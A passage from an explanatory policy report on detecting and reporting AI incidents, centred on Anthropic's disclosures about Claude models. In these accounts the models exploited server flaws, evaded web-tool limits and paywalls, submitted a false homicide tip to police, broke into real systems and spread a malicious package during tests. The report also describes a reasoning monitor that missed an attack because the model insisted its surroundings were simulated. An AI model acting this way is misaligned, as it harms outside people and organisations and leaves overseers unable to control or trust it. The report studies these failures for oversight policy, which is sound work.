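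ECRI has also opened its voluntary reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, August 2026). Neither project gives ECRI the power to stop anyone from using a device. Its chief executive has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). A hospital that decides this before buying the software could stop using a faulty device long before a formal recall.

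### What Anthropic found in its own logs

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

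In one case, a model gave false information to the police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

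The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept the tip from detectives, but it had also made it less likely that anyone would ask who sent it. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

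Anthropic had found more serious incidents earlier in the year. In four sets of hacking exercises, its models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

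The table shows how long it took to find these incidents and one that occurred in a British government test.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Three other sets of intrusions during hacking exercises | From April 2026 | By July 30, 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts outside its task in the British test | July 2026 | By August 4, 2026 |
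| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28, 2026 |

The January incident took longest to find because the first search missed it. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered that it had left out a set of records. It then searched about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely. That search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

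The wider search is reassuring about hacking incidents, but it ended before Anthropic found the false police tip. A search for intrusions may miss a model that fills in a form it should have left alone. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

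### Incidents before release

All of these incidents happened in testing, not while customers were using the models. One involved an early version of a model and another a research model that Anthropic used internally, so duties that begin on release day would not have covered either. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it sent the false tip, but it did so in one of Anthropic's own tests. A rule covering only incidents during customer use would have excluded it.

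In medicine, it makes sense to start postmarket duties at release because a diagnostic program normally can't affect patients until a hospital uses it. But an AI agent with internet access can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. A fast track for such agents would need duties that start when an agent can first reach the outside world.

The incidents also show the limits of checks before release. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did better as an outside tester of Mythos 5. In nine of its 43 trials, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment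 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That 21% rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the institute had set the model a hacking task, allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards.

Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught its three main hacking incidents. The new monitors that can block an action in progress caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the attack as harmless. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can fail when that account is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

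### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A developer's options after finding a fault depend on how it released the model. If the developer hosts the model, customers send their requests to computers it controls, so it can add a filter, replace the model or shut the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The developer can also keep logs and search them again when it learns what to look for.

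Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that people need to run it. Anyone can then download the model and use it on their own computers. The developer can remove the file from its website and publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have, and those who want the dangerous version have no reason to update. The removal time, as used in the earlier worked example, therefore has no upper limit.

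Publishing a model's weights also prevents most monitoring. If somebody uses a downloaded model to attack a company, the developer has no record of it, and the victim may see the attack without being able to tell which model was used. A promise to monitor after release therefore offers much less protection for these models, and a regulator would need to rely more on checks before the weights are published.

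A developer could host the model first and publish the weights only after a period without serious incidents. That would reveal many ordinary faults but show less about deliberate misuse, because people who download a model can retrain it to remove safeguards that worked well while the developer hosted it.

### Deadlines for reporting

California and New York have laws requiring large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

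These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so neither law would have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to find the police tip. Anthropic then took nine more days to tell the police, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's if the laws had applied. The laws probably would not have applied, because California's definition of a critical incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Reports under these laws also go to state officials, who would still have to warn the people affected.

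Faster reports can be less accurate. In July, Anthropic described its first three hacking incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion and that their behaviour was reckless. It blamed the earlier mistake partly on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. A regulator that sets a 72-hour deadline should therefore expect first reports to be incomplete and require a fuller one later.

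A company that never looks for incidents can comply with any reporting deadline, so a law meant to reduce the time before discovery would have to regulate how companies search. It could require developers to keep records of what their models do, scan those records at set intervals, and show how many incidents planted as a test the scans detect.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders with access to a developer's records could find incidents that the company missed or chose not to look for. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents ran for an initial eight weeks and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto their reports but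 can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

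OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, while METR's access at Anthropic appears broader. Broader access helps assessors find unexpected problems, since an assessor whose agreed scope covers only hacking tests might never see the records of a model filling in web forms. But four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem than six people from one organisation.

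Both arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators have no power to stop a release. They also need the company's continued cooperation, which could make them reluctant to criticise it harshly. Still, they are among the few outsiders who can see what models do before release, and a regulator could make such access a condition of a fast track. The arrangements were at most two months old in early December, so it would be too early to judge the results.

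### Harms nobody reported

Incident data cannot show how many harms went unreported. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's hacking incidents had not noticed the activity before Anthropic contacted them. Without Anthropic's search, those incidents would probably never have been counted. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose is therefore also unfair, because a company that searches 481 million records will find more incidents than a company that doesn't search.

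If two sources collect reports separately, their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. In Ren's study of medical devices, 41 devices appeared in the European notices, and 16 of those (39%) also appeared in MAUDE. If MAUDE included 39% of all devices with reportable problems, its 52 devices would imply a total of about 133. The two sources together included only 77, so about 56 would be missing from both. The 22 recalled devices without a report suggest that both sources did miss at least some devices with problems.

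This estimate assumes that a device in one source is no more likely than any other device to appear in the second. Widely sold devices are more likely to appear in both, which would make the estimate too low. Some of the reports concern trivial problems, so 56 is not a count of dangerous devices. The method also cannot count a harm that had no chance of entering either source, such as a tumour that the software missed and a doctor found two years later without going back to the old scan.
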